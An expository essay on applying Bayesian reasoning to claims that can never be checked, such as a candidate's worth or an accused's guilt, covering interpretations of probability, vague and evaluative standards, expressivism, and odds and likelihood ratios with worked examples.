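# Degrees of belief in propositions that cannot be checked

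## Claims that cannot be checked, and what is meant by their probability

A degree of belief is a number expressing how strongly a person believes a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Bayesian reasoning is a method for keeping these numbers consistent and changing them in response to evidence. Textbook examples usually involve claims that can be checked by waiting or measuring, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a patient has a certain disease.

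A selection committee must judge whether "this candidate is worthy" is true, but it will never find out whether it was right. A jury has the same problem with "the accused is guilty". The French mathematician Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), held that mathematics can never establish whether an accused person is guilty, and he thought that even a confession does not come very near to certainty.

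The committee and the jury have to judge a proposition, a statement that is either true or false. A proposition is uncheckable if the people who must judge it will never find out whether it is true, either for practical reasons or because finding out is impossible in principle.

### Why a claim may be uncheckable

Sometimes a claim cannot be checked because the evidence has gone. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, compared the claim that it will rain in Russell Square, London, tomorrow with the claim that a particular number of raindrops fell there last winter. A bookmaker and a gambler know neither answer when they bet, but they can expect to learn the first by waiting a day. They would probably agree that nothing will ever decide the second. A definite number of drops fell, but nobody counted them and the water has drained away.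 Old criminal cases are often like this, once the witnesses have died and the papers have burned.

In other cases no instrument could establish the fact, even at the time. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni use an example from quantum mechanics, where an observer can learn an electron's position or its energy but not both, so a claim about the two together cannot be checked. The example is a little awkward because many physicists would deny that there is a joint fact. A person's intention is a more ordinary case. Whether the accused meant to kill matters a great deal to a court, but the court must infer this from behaviour and testimony because no device can read intentions.

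A claim may also be about what would have happened under a different decision. When the committee rejects a candidate, it never learns how she would have done in the job. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on comparing machine predictions with human decisions, describes the same gap in bail hearings: a court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases the defendant. Lenders likewise see repayment only from people they lent to. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample. A committee that uses the people it hired to learn about the people it rejected has to assume that the two groups are alike, even though it selected candidates in order to make the groups differ.

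Finally, people may dispute the standard itself. Two committee members can agree on every fact in the file and still disagree about worth, because one judges it by brilliance and the other by reliability. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a paper on prediction markets, points to a vast category of sentences, commonly called subjective, that people find meaningful even though they have no obvious basis in empirical fact.

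Poisson found that the standard shifts even in criminal trials. He argued that a juror really decides whether the probability of guilt is high enough to convict, not whether the accused is guilty, so "convictable" would be more exact than "guilty". The required probability varies between jurors, so two jurors with the same degree of belief in guilt can vote in opposite ways. It is also lower in an army facing the enemy or in a trial for espionage. For elections, the standard was stipulated by the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician whose *Essai* of 1785 applied probability to voting. Barnett's *The French Connection* (2020) explains that he defined the correct choice as the candidate who would best serve the common good. Others could have chosen a different definition, but without one, a probability of worth is not the probability of any definite claim.

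These obstacles often occur together. "The rejected candidate was worthy" concerns a career that never happened and uses a word with no agreed meaning. The obstacles also depend on who is asking, since the accused usually knows whether he did it. Flaminio and colleagues therefore sort claims relative to a person's information into those the person can already decide, those the person will later be able to decide whether they are true or false, and those the person will never be able to decide. They also give a case that fits none of these categories. Someone who watches a computer program run will find out that it stops, if it does, but no amount of watching will establish that it runs forever. A convict's innocence can be similar. New evidence may one day prove it, but if the convict is guilty and keeps protesting his innocence, the absence of such evidence alone never quite settles the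 question.

All this supposes that an uncheckable claim is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* describes one account of philosophical realism, on which a statement can be determinately true or false even if nobody can gather evidence either way. The philosopher Michael Dummett attributed a view of this kind to the logician Gottlob Frege, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*. Dummett's best-known work developed the opposing view, anti-realism, which links the meaning of a statement to how people would find out whether it is true. If worth includes courage and the candidate has never faced danger, a realist will still say that she is either brave or not, but an anti-realist may reply that nothing makes either answer correct.

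Ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires that exactly one of a claim and its denial be true, so it relies on the realist view, at least as a working assumption. That assumption is fairly safe for claims about raindrops, but much less so for claims about what is "worthy", which may be neither true nor false until somebody defines the word.

### Bayes' theorem with one piece of evidence

A hypothesis is a proposition that someone treats as possibly true and weighs against evidence. Let H stand for "this candidate is worthy", not-H for its denial, and E for a piece of evidence, say a glowing reference from a former employer. The method uses these quantities:

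- The prior, P(H), is the degree of belief in H before taking E into account.
- The likelihood, P(E|H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. There is a second likelihood, P(E|not-H), for the case where it is false.
- The posterior, P(H|E), is the degree of belief in H after taking E into account.

A "prior" probability comes before a particular piece of evidence, but it can reflect earlier evidence. Poisson made this point against Laplace, whose formula for jury verdicts started with no presumption of guilt. Poisson objected that officials had already detained the accused person and committed him for trial before he reached the assize court, and that this alone should put the prior probability of guilt above 1/2.

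People can easily mistake a likelihood for a posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with American deaths in the year 2000. Roughly 2.4 million people died, including about 1.36 million of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older. If a randomly chosen American died that year, the probability that they were 75 or older is 1.36/2.4, or 0.57. If they were 75 or older, the probability that they died is 1.36/16.6, or 0.082. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about seven, although both count the same deaths in the numerator.

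Bayes' theorem leads from likelihoods to the posterior. By definition, P(H|E) is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. The probability that both are true equals P(H) × P(E|H). The evidence can turn up with a worthy candidate or with an unworthy one, so its total probability is the sum of those two cases. This gives

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not-H) × P(E|not-H)]

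Suppose a committee member starts with a prior of 0.30. She thinks that a worthy candidate would get a glowing reference with probability 0.80 and an unworthy one with probability 0.40, since employers are often generous. It helps to picture 100 candidates like this one. On her figures 30 are worthy, and 24 of those have glowing references. The other 70 are unworthy, and 28 of them have glowing references too. Of the 52 candidates with such references, 24 are worthy, so her posterior is 24/52, or about 0.46. The reference has raised her belief by a good deal and still left it under one half. Had she thought that unworthy candidates get glowing references just as often as worthy ones, her belief would have stayed at 0.30. (Statisticians also write the rule in terms of odds, which is handier when there are several pieces of evidence.)

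The formula is only algebra. It becomes a rule for changing one's mind when combined with a further principle, called conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that a person who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should adopt the old conditional probability P(H|E) as the new degree of belief in H.

The inputs are a bigger worry for a committee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about a hypothesis can often agree on the likelihoods, because they know how often such evidence appears when the hypothesis is true, or because the hypothesis logically implies the evidence. Doctors know how often a test detects a disease because they have tried it on patients whose disease they had confirmed by other means. No committee has a group of people confirmed to be worthy whose references it could check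 in the same way, so its 0.80 and 0.40 are also judgements, and the theorem guarantees only that the 0.46 follows from them.

### Four readings of probability

The arithmetic above does not depend on what probabilities measure. Its rules, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put in their standard form in 1933, are that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) surveys the main views of what probabilities measure, and these four matter most for claims that cannot be checked.

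**Long-run frequency.** On this view, a probability is a proportion. The English logician John Venn, writing in 1876 about male and female births, held that it was nothing more. But actual proportions can mislead. A fair coin may land heads nine times in ten tosses, and a coin tossed only once lands heads either always or never. Richard von Mises and others therefore identified probability with the proportion that an endless series of trials would approach.

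On the **propensity** view, a probability is a physical tendency in things. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", which he compared to a person's habit. Karl Popper later attributed the tendency to the whole arrangement for throwing the die. He wanted to make sense of probability statements about single physical events, such as the decay of one radium atom.

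**Logical relation.** A probability is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, as premises support a conclusion in logic, except that the support can be partial. John Maynard Keynes defended this reading in 1921, and Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate such degrees from the structure of a simple language. In a world of three individuals and one property, his preferred method gives each individual a probability of 1/2 of having the property. Learning that one of them has it raises the probability for each of the others to 2/3. Infinitely many other methods also raise the probability, but by different amounts, and Carnap's main defence of his own was that it is simple and natural. Some philosophers hold that evidential support is objective without claiming that it is a matter of logic. They would say that in a criminal investigation there may be a fact about how strongly the evidence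 points to each suspect, whatever anyone thinks.

**Personal degree of belief.** On the personal theory, a probability is how confident a particular person is. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at this theory independently in the 1920s, and both measured degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Ramsey doubted that Keynes's logical relations existed. He could not perceive them, and others agreed so little about them that he suspected they could not either. Gillies writes in *The subjective theory* that Ms A and Mr B may both be perfectly reasonable and have the same evidence, yet hold different degrees of belief, so one should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's and not of *the* probability.

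The frequency reading does not apply to a single candidate. Von Mises accepted this sort of consequence, saying that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". A committee could instead ask what share of applicants with this record are worthy. But the candidate belongs to many groups, such as people with doctorates and people who have changed jobs twice, and the share may differ from group to group. And if nobody can check whether any one person is worthy, nobody can count the worthy members of a group the way life insurers count deaths.

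The propensity interpretation works a little better. It makes some sense to say that this candidate has a tendency to do well in the post, or that worthy people have a tendency to earn good references. But the committee has to reason from the reference back to the worth, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out in 1985 that propensities do not run from effect to cause. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive result has no propensity to have come from a sick patient. A propensity might therefore be the basis for one of the committee's likelihoods, though it is hard to see how the posterior could be a propensity.

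The logical and personal readings do apply to a single candidate. If the 0.46 is a logical probability, it is how strongly the file supports her worth, and the member who arrived at it could be wrong. If it is a personal probability, it is that member's own confidence, and a colleague may reasonably settle on 0.60. Philosophers still disagree about whether evidence ever determines a single correct number. The personal reading is the safer starting point because it requires only that the judges have opinions and keep them consistent, and nobody has to show that a uniquely correct opinion exists. Frequencies are still useful as evidence on this reading. For example, a member who knows how often an employer writes glowing references should take that into account when setting her likelihoods.

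The method is older than most of this debate. Poisson credited Condorcet's 1785 book with the idea of treating the guilt or innocence of the accused as the unknown cause of a verdict, and using Bayes' principle to infer that cause from the observed verdict. Barnett writes that Condorcet treated elections in a similar way, taking statements such as "A is better than B" to be true or false and asking how probable they were.

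## Turning a claim into two opposite hypotheses

A committee member who wants to apply Bayes' theorem to "this candidate is worthy" has to state two hypotheses, H and not-H. Exactly one of them must be true, so that her degrees of belief in the two add up to 1. Each must also be definite enough for her to say how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

The opposite of a claim is its denial, which covers every case the claim leaves out. It is easy to choose instead two claims that cannot both be true but can both be false. "She would be excellent" and "she would be hopeless" are such a pair, since most people are neither. Someone who weighs only these two ignores the possibility that she would be middling, and will mistake evidence against "hopeless" for evidence in favour of "excellent". In a murder trial, "the accused did it" and "somebody else did it" are both false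 if the death was an accident.

### What "not worthy" contains

This breadth makes it hard to say how probable the evidence would be if H were false. A prosecutor usually offers one account of what happened. "Not guilty" is true if another person did it, if the death was an accident, or if the accused acted in self-defence, and a bloodstained coat is more probable in some of these cases than in others. To get a single likelihood, the judge has to divide not-H into alternatives K1, K2 and so on, which do not overlap and which together cover all of it, and then take a weighted average:

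P(E|not-H) = P(E|K1) × P(K1|not-H) + P(E|K2) × P(K2|not-H) + ...

Each weight P(Ki|not-H) is the probability of that alternative if H is false, so the weights add up to 1.

The committee member in the earlier example thought that an unworthy candidate would get a glowing reference with probability 0.40. She might have reached that figure like this:

| If the candidate is not worthy, she... | Weight | Probability of a glowing reference | Product |
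|---|---|---|---|
| falls just short of the standard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| falls far short, and her employer would like to keep her | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| falls far short, and her employer wants to be rid of her | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 |

Suppose she had never thought of employers who praise people to get rid of them. With the other two alternatives in the same proportion, her likelihood would have been 0.34, and the reference would have raised her belief in H from 0.30 to 0.50 instead of 0.46. If a colleague then mentioned the missing possibility, her belief should change, although she would have learned nothing new about the candidate. In *Bayesian Variations*, a thesis on extensions of Bayesian theory, Vallinder (2018) calls this awareness growth and notes that the rules for it are much weaker than those for responding to evidence, because conditionalization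 covers only the possibilities a person already has in mind.

"Worthy" is also a mixture, of the barely adequate and the outstanding, so the same sum gives P(E|H). But a committee has usually discussed what it is looking for, and seldom all the ways a candidate might fall short.

According to D'Agostini (2016), in *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)*, the member cannot leave not-H unanalysed and ask only how well the reference fits a worthy candidate. Nobody can update the probability of a cause without considering at least one other fully specified cause, unless the evidence rules out the first cause completely. For example, a reliable record showing that the accused was in prison on the night of the crime would refute the charge without a rival story. Otherwise, evidence can only shift belief between hypotheses, by an amount that depends on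 how probable the evidence is under each one. If the member says only that the reference is just what she would expect for a worthy candidate, she has given one of the two probabilities she needs.

D'Agostini uses a game to show how such reasoning works. Six boxes hold five balls each, all black or white, and each box has a different number of white balls, from zero to five. Someone picks a box at random. The players draw a ball from it, note the colour and put the ball back, but they may not look inside. Let H be "all five balls are white", which starts with a probability of 1/6. If H is true, every draw is white. If H is false, the box is equally likely to be any of the other five, so the probability of white is the average of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which is 0.4. One white draw therefore raises the probability of H from 1/6 to 1/3.

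The draw also changes the mixture inside not-H. It rules out the box with no white balls and favors boxes with more white balls, so the other four alternatives to H now have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. D'Agostini reports that most of his audiences expect the remaining boxes to stay equally probable. If H is false, the probability of another white ball is now 0.60, so a second white draw raises H to only 0.45. A player who kept using the earlier 0.40 would get 0.56.

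After twenty white draws in a row, the probability that the box has five white balls is 98.9 per cent, and nearly all the remaining probability is that it has four. Similarly, as good evidence accumulates for a strong application, "not worthy" comes to mean "not quite worthy", and more praise of the same sort does little to distinguish that from "worthy".

### Rival candidates are not opposite hypotheses

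When a committee has several candidates for one post, "A is worthy" and "B is worthy" are not opposite hypotheses, because both can be true. In *Concerning the Selections and the Decisions of Assemblies*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that one candidate's merit does not exclude a competitor's, whereas when propositions are contrary, the truth of one excludes the truth of the others.

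He imagined giving each voter an urn with an endless supply of balls. When rating candidates, the voter gives each of them balls in proportion to merit, and can give more to one without giving fewer to another. With contrary propositions, the voter is sure that one of them is true, so the voter has to divide a fixed total, which stands for certainty, and giving more balls to one proposition leaves fewer for the others.

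This matters even if voters reveal only a ranking. Laplace averaged over every distribution of the balls consistent with the ranking. His rule scores three candidates in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, but three contrary propositions in the ratio 11 : 5 : 2, or about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 of the voter's total belief. With only H and not-H, the ratio is 3 : 1. So if a voter reveals only that H is more probable than not-H, the rule assigns them a degree of belief of 0.75 in H, halfway between 0.5 and 1.

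Suppose a member believes "A is worthy" to degree 0.8 and "B is worthy" to degree 0.7. These add up to 1.5, which is consistent because both statements can be true. If she thinks the two questions are unconnected, her belief that both are worthy is 0.56, that only A is worthy 0.24, that only B is worthy 0.14, and that neither is worthy 0.06. The opposite of "A is worthy" is that only B is worthy or neither is, which has probability 0.20. A glowing reference for B may be a reason to give B the post, but it doesn't change that 0.20. The reference would count against a different hypothesis, "A is worthier than B", which is closer to the statements that Condorcet considered. Its opposite is "A is not worthier than B", which includes a tie.

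### Three ways to make "worthy" definite

None of this helps if nobody can say what would make H true. A committee can define that, but any definition slightly changes the original question.

**A threshold on an unseen quality.** The committee might suppose that every candidate has some amount of a quality, such as ability to do the job, and call a candidate worthy if she has at least a certain amount. Exactly one of H and not-H is then true, even if nobody can measure the quality, and the alternatives within each are different amounts of it. D'Agostini's boxes have the same structure, with the number of white balls corresponding to ability. After one white draw, the probability that the box has at least three white balls is 0.80, that it has at least four is 0.60, and that it has five is 0.33. Three committee members could likewise agree about a candidate's probable ability and still report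 0.80, 0.60 and 0.33 because they set different thresholds.

A threshold therefore lets a committee separate disagreement about the candidate from disagreement about the standard. It also requires the committee to rate every candidate on a single scale. To place a brilliant but unreliable candidate and a steady but dull one on that scale, somebody first has to decide how much reliability a given amount of brilliance is worth.

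A **proxy** is a checkable claim that stands in for one that cannot be checked. The committee might ask whether the candidate's supervisor will rate her at least four out of five after two years. It can then estimate the likelihoods from past ratings by counting how many well-rated employees had arrived with glowing references. It can also find out later how good its predictions were, at least for the people it hired.

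To get from ratings back to worth, the committee also needs the probability that a well-rated employee is worthy and the probability that a badly rated one is. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of a good rating is 0.80. The probability of worth is then 0.80 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.2, or 0.60. No record of ratings can provide the 0.7 and the 0.2, because nobody can check whether an employee is worthy. If the committee reports 0.80 as the probability of worth, it assumes that supervisors are never wrong.

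Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, compares juries' verdicts with what the judges in the same trials would have decided. Spencer does not treat the judge's opinion as the correct answer, though that would be convenient, because a judge can be wrong in a case where the jury is right.

Poisson preferred the word "convictable" to "guilty". It describes the strength of the case against the accused, not what the accused did. He took this idea from Laplace, who held that a juror's real task is to judge whether the danger to the public from acquitting a guilty person outweighs the risk of convicting an innocent one. A juror can then go wrong by misjudging the arguments or by setting the required probability too high or too low.

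The new word also changes what counts as a mistake. For Poisson, a conviction is mistaken if the probability of guilt was too low for public safety to require it. The convict may well have committed the crime. Poisson stated that his calculations were not meant to count innocent convicts. He believed there were very few, at least outside political cases, and cited as evidence that the public seldom protested against a conviction and the authorities granted few free pardons. This evidence is weak, because an innocent convict whom everyone believes guilty will cause no protest and receive no pardon.

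Spencer calls Poisson's standard the procedural viewpoint. Under this standard, an acquittal is correct if the accused committed the crime but the prosecution could not prove it. Under what Spencer calls the omniscient viewpoint, the same acquittal is an error, because the correct verdict is the one that an impartial and rational observer with perfect information would reach. Lawyers can use the trial record to argue about whether a verdict was wrong by the procedural standard, even if no one can now find out the truth about the crime. They may still disagree because, as Spencer notes, applying a phrase like "beyond a reasonable doubt" is partly subjective. The omniscient standard is closer to what most people mean by justice, and it does not depend on how well the lawyers presented the case.

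To decide whether the accused is convictable in Poisson's sense, a juror must still find the probability that he is guilty, which means weighing "guilty" against "not guilty" as before. (How high the probability must be is a separate matter.) The term is more useful to someone who sees only how the jurors voted and wants to know whether the verdict was sound. This was Poisson's position when he studied French court records. A hiring committee could similarly call a candidate "appointable" if her file meets the standard the committee ought to apply, in which case a worthy candidate with a thin file would not be appointable, but an unworthy one with a well-crafted file might be.

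### Vague standards and degrees of truth

A committee often does not settle on a definition of "worthy". Its members use the word as people use "bald" or "tall", with clear cases at either end and no exact line between them. One way to handle such a word is to list several precise meanings it might have, find the degree of belief in the claim under each, and take a weighted average.

Suppose a member thinks that "worthy" might mean reliable, well qualified or original, and gives these meanings weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. From the file, she believes to degree 0.90 that the candidate is reliable, to degree 0.60 that she is well qualified, and to degree 0.35 that she is original. Her overall belief that the candidate is worthy is

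0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.70

Under each meaning the candidate is either worthy or not worthy, so the two hypotheses remain opposites and their averages still add up to 1. Vallinder builds a more general system in a similar way, representing a moral claim by the set of moral theories on which it is true. If the claim also depends on the facts, he uses pairs, each combining a complete way the world might be with a moral theory. The probability of the claim is the total probability of the pairs that make it true.

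It is less clear what the weights measure. If the job description had a definite meaning and the member has forgotten it, her 0.5 is an ordinary degree of belief. But there may be no fact about which meaning is right. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, argues that vagueness is indecision about where to draw lines. On that view, her 0.5 would reflect how inclined she is to adopt a standard, and there would be no correct standard for her to discover.

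*Normative certitude for expressivists* (Ridge, 2018) discusses an example that the philosopher Stephen Schiffer used to illustrate the difference. Sally can see exactly how much hair Tom has and still hesitate to call him bald. She does not think she has missed some further fact about his baldness. Ridge adds that people who are uncertain normally suppose that more investigation might help, at least in principle, but nobody expects this with a borderline bald man. He also observes that people agonise over whether they must give all their money to charity, but not over whether to call such a man bald. Some doubts about worth are therefore like Sally's, while others are about something the judge feels she could get wrong.

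Some theories of vagueness allow truth itself to come in degrees, so that "Tom is bald" might be 0.7 true. This is different from believing to degree 0.7 that he is bald. If Tom is behind a door, with a 70 per cent chance that he has no hair and a 30 per cent chance that he has a full head of it, opening the door will move the belief to 1 or 0. If he is in plain view and the claim is 0.7 true, there is nothing more to find out, and an observer could be completely certain that it is 0.7 true.

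Degrees of truth and probabilities also follow different rules. In the best-known logic of degrees of truth, "P and Q" is as true as the less true of its two parts. If "she is worthy" is 0.7 true and "she is not worthy" is 0.3 true, then "she is worthy and not worthy" is 0.3 true, but the probability of that contradiction is always zero. So a committee cannot put degrees of truth into Bayes' theorem, which relies on H and not-H never being true together.

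A committee may be unsure of the facts and also be using a vague word. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses how to understand degrees of belief in such cases. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith proposed that a degree of belief is an expected degree of truth. If a member thinks "the candidate is worthy" is equally likely to be fully true or only 0.4 true, the member's degree of belief is 0.7. But it would also be 0.7 if the committee knew everything about the candidate and the claim was 0.7 true. Another reference might change the committee's mind in the first case but would be a waste of time in the second. A committee would do better to report its belief under each meaning separately, along with the average if it needs one.

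### If "worthy" only expresses an attitude

Some philosophers, called non-cognitivists, hold that value judgements are desires or similar attitudes rather than beliefs. Most are also expressivists, who explain the meaning of a value word by the attitude people use it to express. On the simplest version, to call a candidate worthy is to express approval of her, much like cheering. A cheer is neither true nor false, so it is hard to see what a probability of 0.70 would apply to.

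Michael Smith turned this into a precise challenge in his 2002 paper *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*. As Ridge explains, value judgements vary in how confident a person is, how much value the person sees, and how well the judgement would survive new information and reflection. For example, a committee member may be almost certain that one candidate is slightly better than average and have only a faint suspicion that another is a genius. Desires vary only in strength and stability, so if the strength of her approval reflects how much value she sees, nothing is left to represent her confidence.

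The stability of a person's opinion cannot measure how confident she is in it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she has just read. She is very confident in each opinion but doesn't hold any of them for long.

Ridge tried to explain confidence partly by how strongly a person wants to act as an ideal adviser would approve, compared with the person's other desires. Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and moral certitude*, objected that desires have no maximum strength, so nothing would correspond to complete certainty, or a degree of belief of 1. They also pointed out that falling in love gives people strong new desires, which makes all their other desires relatively weaker. On Ridge's theory, they would become less certain of all their moral views, which is absurd.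 Measuring the desire on its own does not help, since depression can weaken a person's desires without making the person less sure of what is right. Ridge gave up the theory because of problems like these.

Expressivists also have trouble with the word "not", which matters here because Bayes' theorem needs a not-H. A member who does not think that the candidate is worthy, perhaps because she has not read the file, differs from a member who thinks that the candidate is not worthy. If thinking the candidate worthy is approving of her, then the first member does not approve. The second has an opinion, and the expressivist must find an attitude for it and explain why it conflicts with approval. Mark Schroeder's solution is a general attitude he calls "being for". On his account, thinking the candidate worthy is being for admiring her, and thinking her not worthy is being for *not* admiring her.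 These attitudes conflict because a member cannot both admire her and not admire her.

In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) uses the same attitude to answer Michael Smith. If being for something comes in degrees, a member can be strongly for admiring a candidate a little, which corresponds to being nearly sure that the candidate is slightly worthy. The member can also be weakly for admiring the candidate a great deal. Sepielli argues that any form of non-cognitivism with a chance of solving the problems about "not" and other logical words can also meet Smith's challenge.

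Degrees of an attitude are probabilities only if they follow certain rules. Staffel (2019), in *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism*, argues that an expressivist must both find an attitude whose degrees can represent uncertainty and defend rules of rationality for those degrees. One such rule would be that a person's degrees for H and not-H must add up to 1. This is reasonable for beliefs because one of the two is true, but an expressivist cannot start from that reason.

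MacAskill and colleagues doubt that being for can obey such rules. Everyone should be certain that the candidate is either worthy or not worthy, so on Sepielli's account a member must be for "admiring her or not admiring her" to degree 1. A member who is for admiring the candidate only to degree 0.8 then seems to prefer "admiring her or not admiring her" to admiring her, which they compare to preferring "being happy or not being happy" to being happy. They also imagine a demon that threatens to torture a person's family unless the person is for blaming people who break promises. The threat gives the person a good reason to be for blaming them, but no evidence that breaking promises is wrong.

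Ridge now thinks it was a mistake to look for confidence inside the attitude. On a common view, a person's confidence in a factual claim is roughly how much they would risk on its being true. Ridge argues that expressivists can say the same about value claims, provided they have already explained how such claims work in sentences with "not" and "if". This is the most promising of the replies because it puts beliefs about facts and judgements of value on one scale, and people do compare them. For example, a member can be surer that the candidate has a doctorate than that she is worthy. The remaining problem is to explain what it would mean to win a bet that someone is worthy.

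Others reject some of the challenge's assumptions. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2022) interprets moral doubt as having mixed attitudes, and argues that this differs fundamentally from uncertain belief and needs a different response. A committee that accepted this would have no reason to expect its doubts to obey the rules of probability. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests giving up non-cognitivism about moral attitudes, so that people can have genuine beliefs about moral questions and degrees of belief in the answers.

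James Lenman, an expressivist, offered an idea that a committee could use while philosophers still disagree. He suggested that to wonder whether an act is wrong is to wonder whether an improved version of oneself would disapprove of it. A member could take H to be "I would approve of this candidate if I were fully informed and thinking clearly". That is a claim about her own psychology, and the references and the interview are evidence for or against it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can be sure what an improved self would approve of and still doubt whether its approval is a sign of what is right. The member's H is therefore another stand-in for worth, like the supervisor's rating, but nobody will ever be able to look it up.

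## Updating on evidence about a candidate

A selection committee usually has several pieces of evidence about a candidate, such as a work sample, references and a record of how she did in her last job. It can apply Bayes' theorem to them one after another, using the posterior from each as the prior for the next. The arithmetic is much simpler with odds than with probabilities.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

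The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, and a probability of 0.30 to odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Bayes' theorem gives the posteriors of H and not-H as two fractions with the same denominator:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

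P(not-H|E) = P(not-H) × P(E|not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. The glowing reference in the first example had a probability of 0.80 if H was true and 0.40 if H was false, so it doubled the odds from 0.43 to 0.86. Odds of 0.86 correspond to a probability of 0.46, the same result as before. Statisticians also call the ratio the Bayes factor, and D'Agostini mentions the name "Bayes-Turing factor", after the mathematician Alan Turing.

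The odds form separates the strength of the evidence from the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of an HIV test that is positive for 99 per cent of infected people and 5 per cent of uninfected people. A positive result multiplies anyone's odds of infection by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. This raises the probability of infection from 0.10 to 0.69 for a patient in a high-risk group, but only from 0.001 to 0.02 for one in a very low-risk group.

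Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, however small they are. This helps anyone who has to judge a reference, because the probability that a referee would write exactly these 400 words is tiny whether or not the candidate is worthy. The statistician I. J. Good makes the same point about criminal trials in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). He thinks a juror must find it easier to judge the ratio directly, because each likelihood may be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

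Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. They used the logarithm of the ratio, which Good later called the weight of evidence. Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, so the rule becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Evidence for H has a positive weight and evidence against H has a negative one. Turing's unit was the deciban, and a ratio's weight in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number is 4/5 as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about 1 deciban. An observer can keep a running total of these weights.

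Good believed that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. If so, a committee arguing over whether a reference deserves a ratio of 1.6 or 1.7 is debating a difference too small for its members to perceive.

Good objects to measuring evidence by how far it moves the probability, because a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 would then count the same as a rise from 3/4 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for the first, but no finite ratio is enough for the second, because it ends in certainty. In *The Bayes' factor*, Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021) also argue that the Bayes factor is the best measure of the value of evidence in court.

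### A worked example

A new candidate has a prior of 0.30. Her file contains a strong work sample, a warm reference and a report that she missed a deadline in her last job. The inputs in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if worthy | Probability if not worthy | Ratio | Decibans | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | | −3.68 | 0.30 |
| Strong work sample | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | +4.77 | 0.56 |
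| Warm reference | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | +2.04 | 0.67 |
| Missed deadline | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | −3.98 | 0.45 |

The three ratios multiply to 1.92, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.82, a probability of about 0.45. A colleague who started from 0.50 would finish at 0.66. In decibans, the total is −0.85, just below zero, which represents even odds. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such candidates, 3,000 are worthy and 7,000 are unworthy. This combination of evidence would appear for 144 of the worthy candidates and 175 of the unworthy ones, so the share of candidates with this evidence who are worthy is 144 out of 319, or 0.45.

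The order of the evidence affects the member's belief along the way but not the final result. If she hears about the missed deadline first, her belief drops to 0.15, then rises to 0.22 with the reference and 0.45 with the work sample. Good recommends imagining the evidence in a different order, and also judging the odds directly to see whether they match the calculation. If a member reads the whole file and feels 0.70 sure rather than 0.45, either her feeling is wrong or one of her inputs is not what she really thinks.

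Turing discovered another check: if H is false, the ratio in favour of H must average exactly 1 over all the possible results. An unworthy candidate produces a strong work sample with probability 0.2, for a ratio of 3, and a weaker one with probability 0.8, for a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. Someone who estimates ratios by feel can easily break this rule, for example by saying that a strong sample triples the odds but a weak one leaves them unchanged. No probabilities fit that pair of ratios, because a weak sample has to lower the odds if a strong one raises them.

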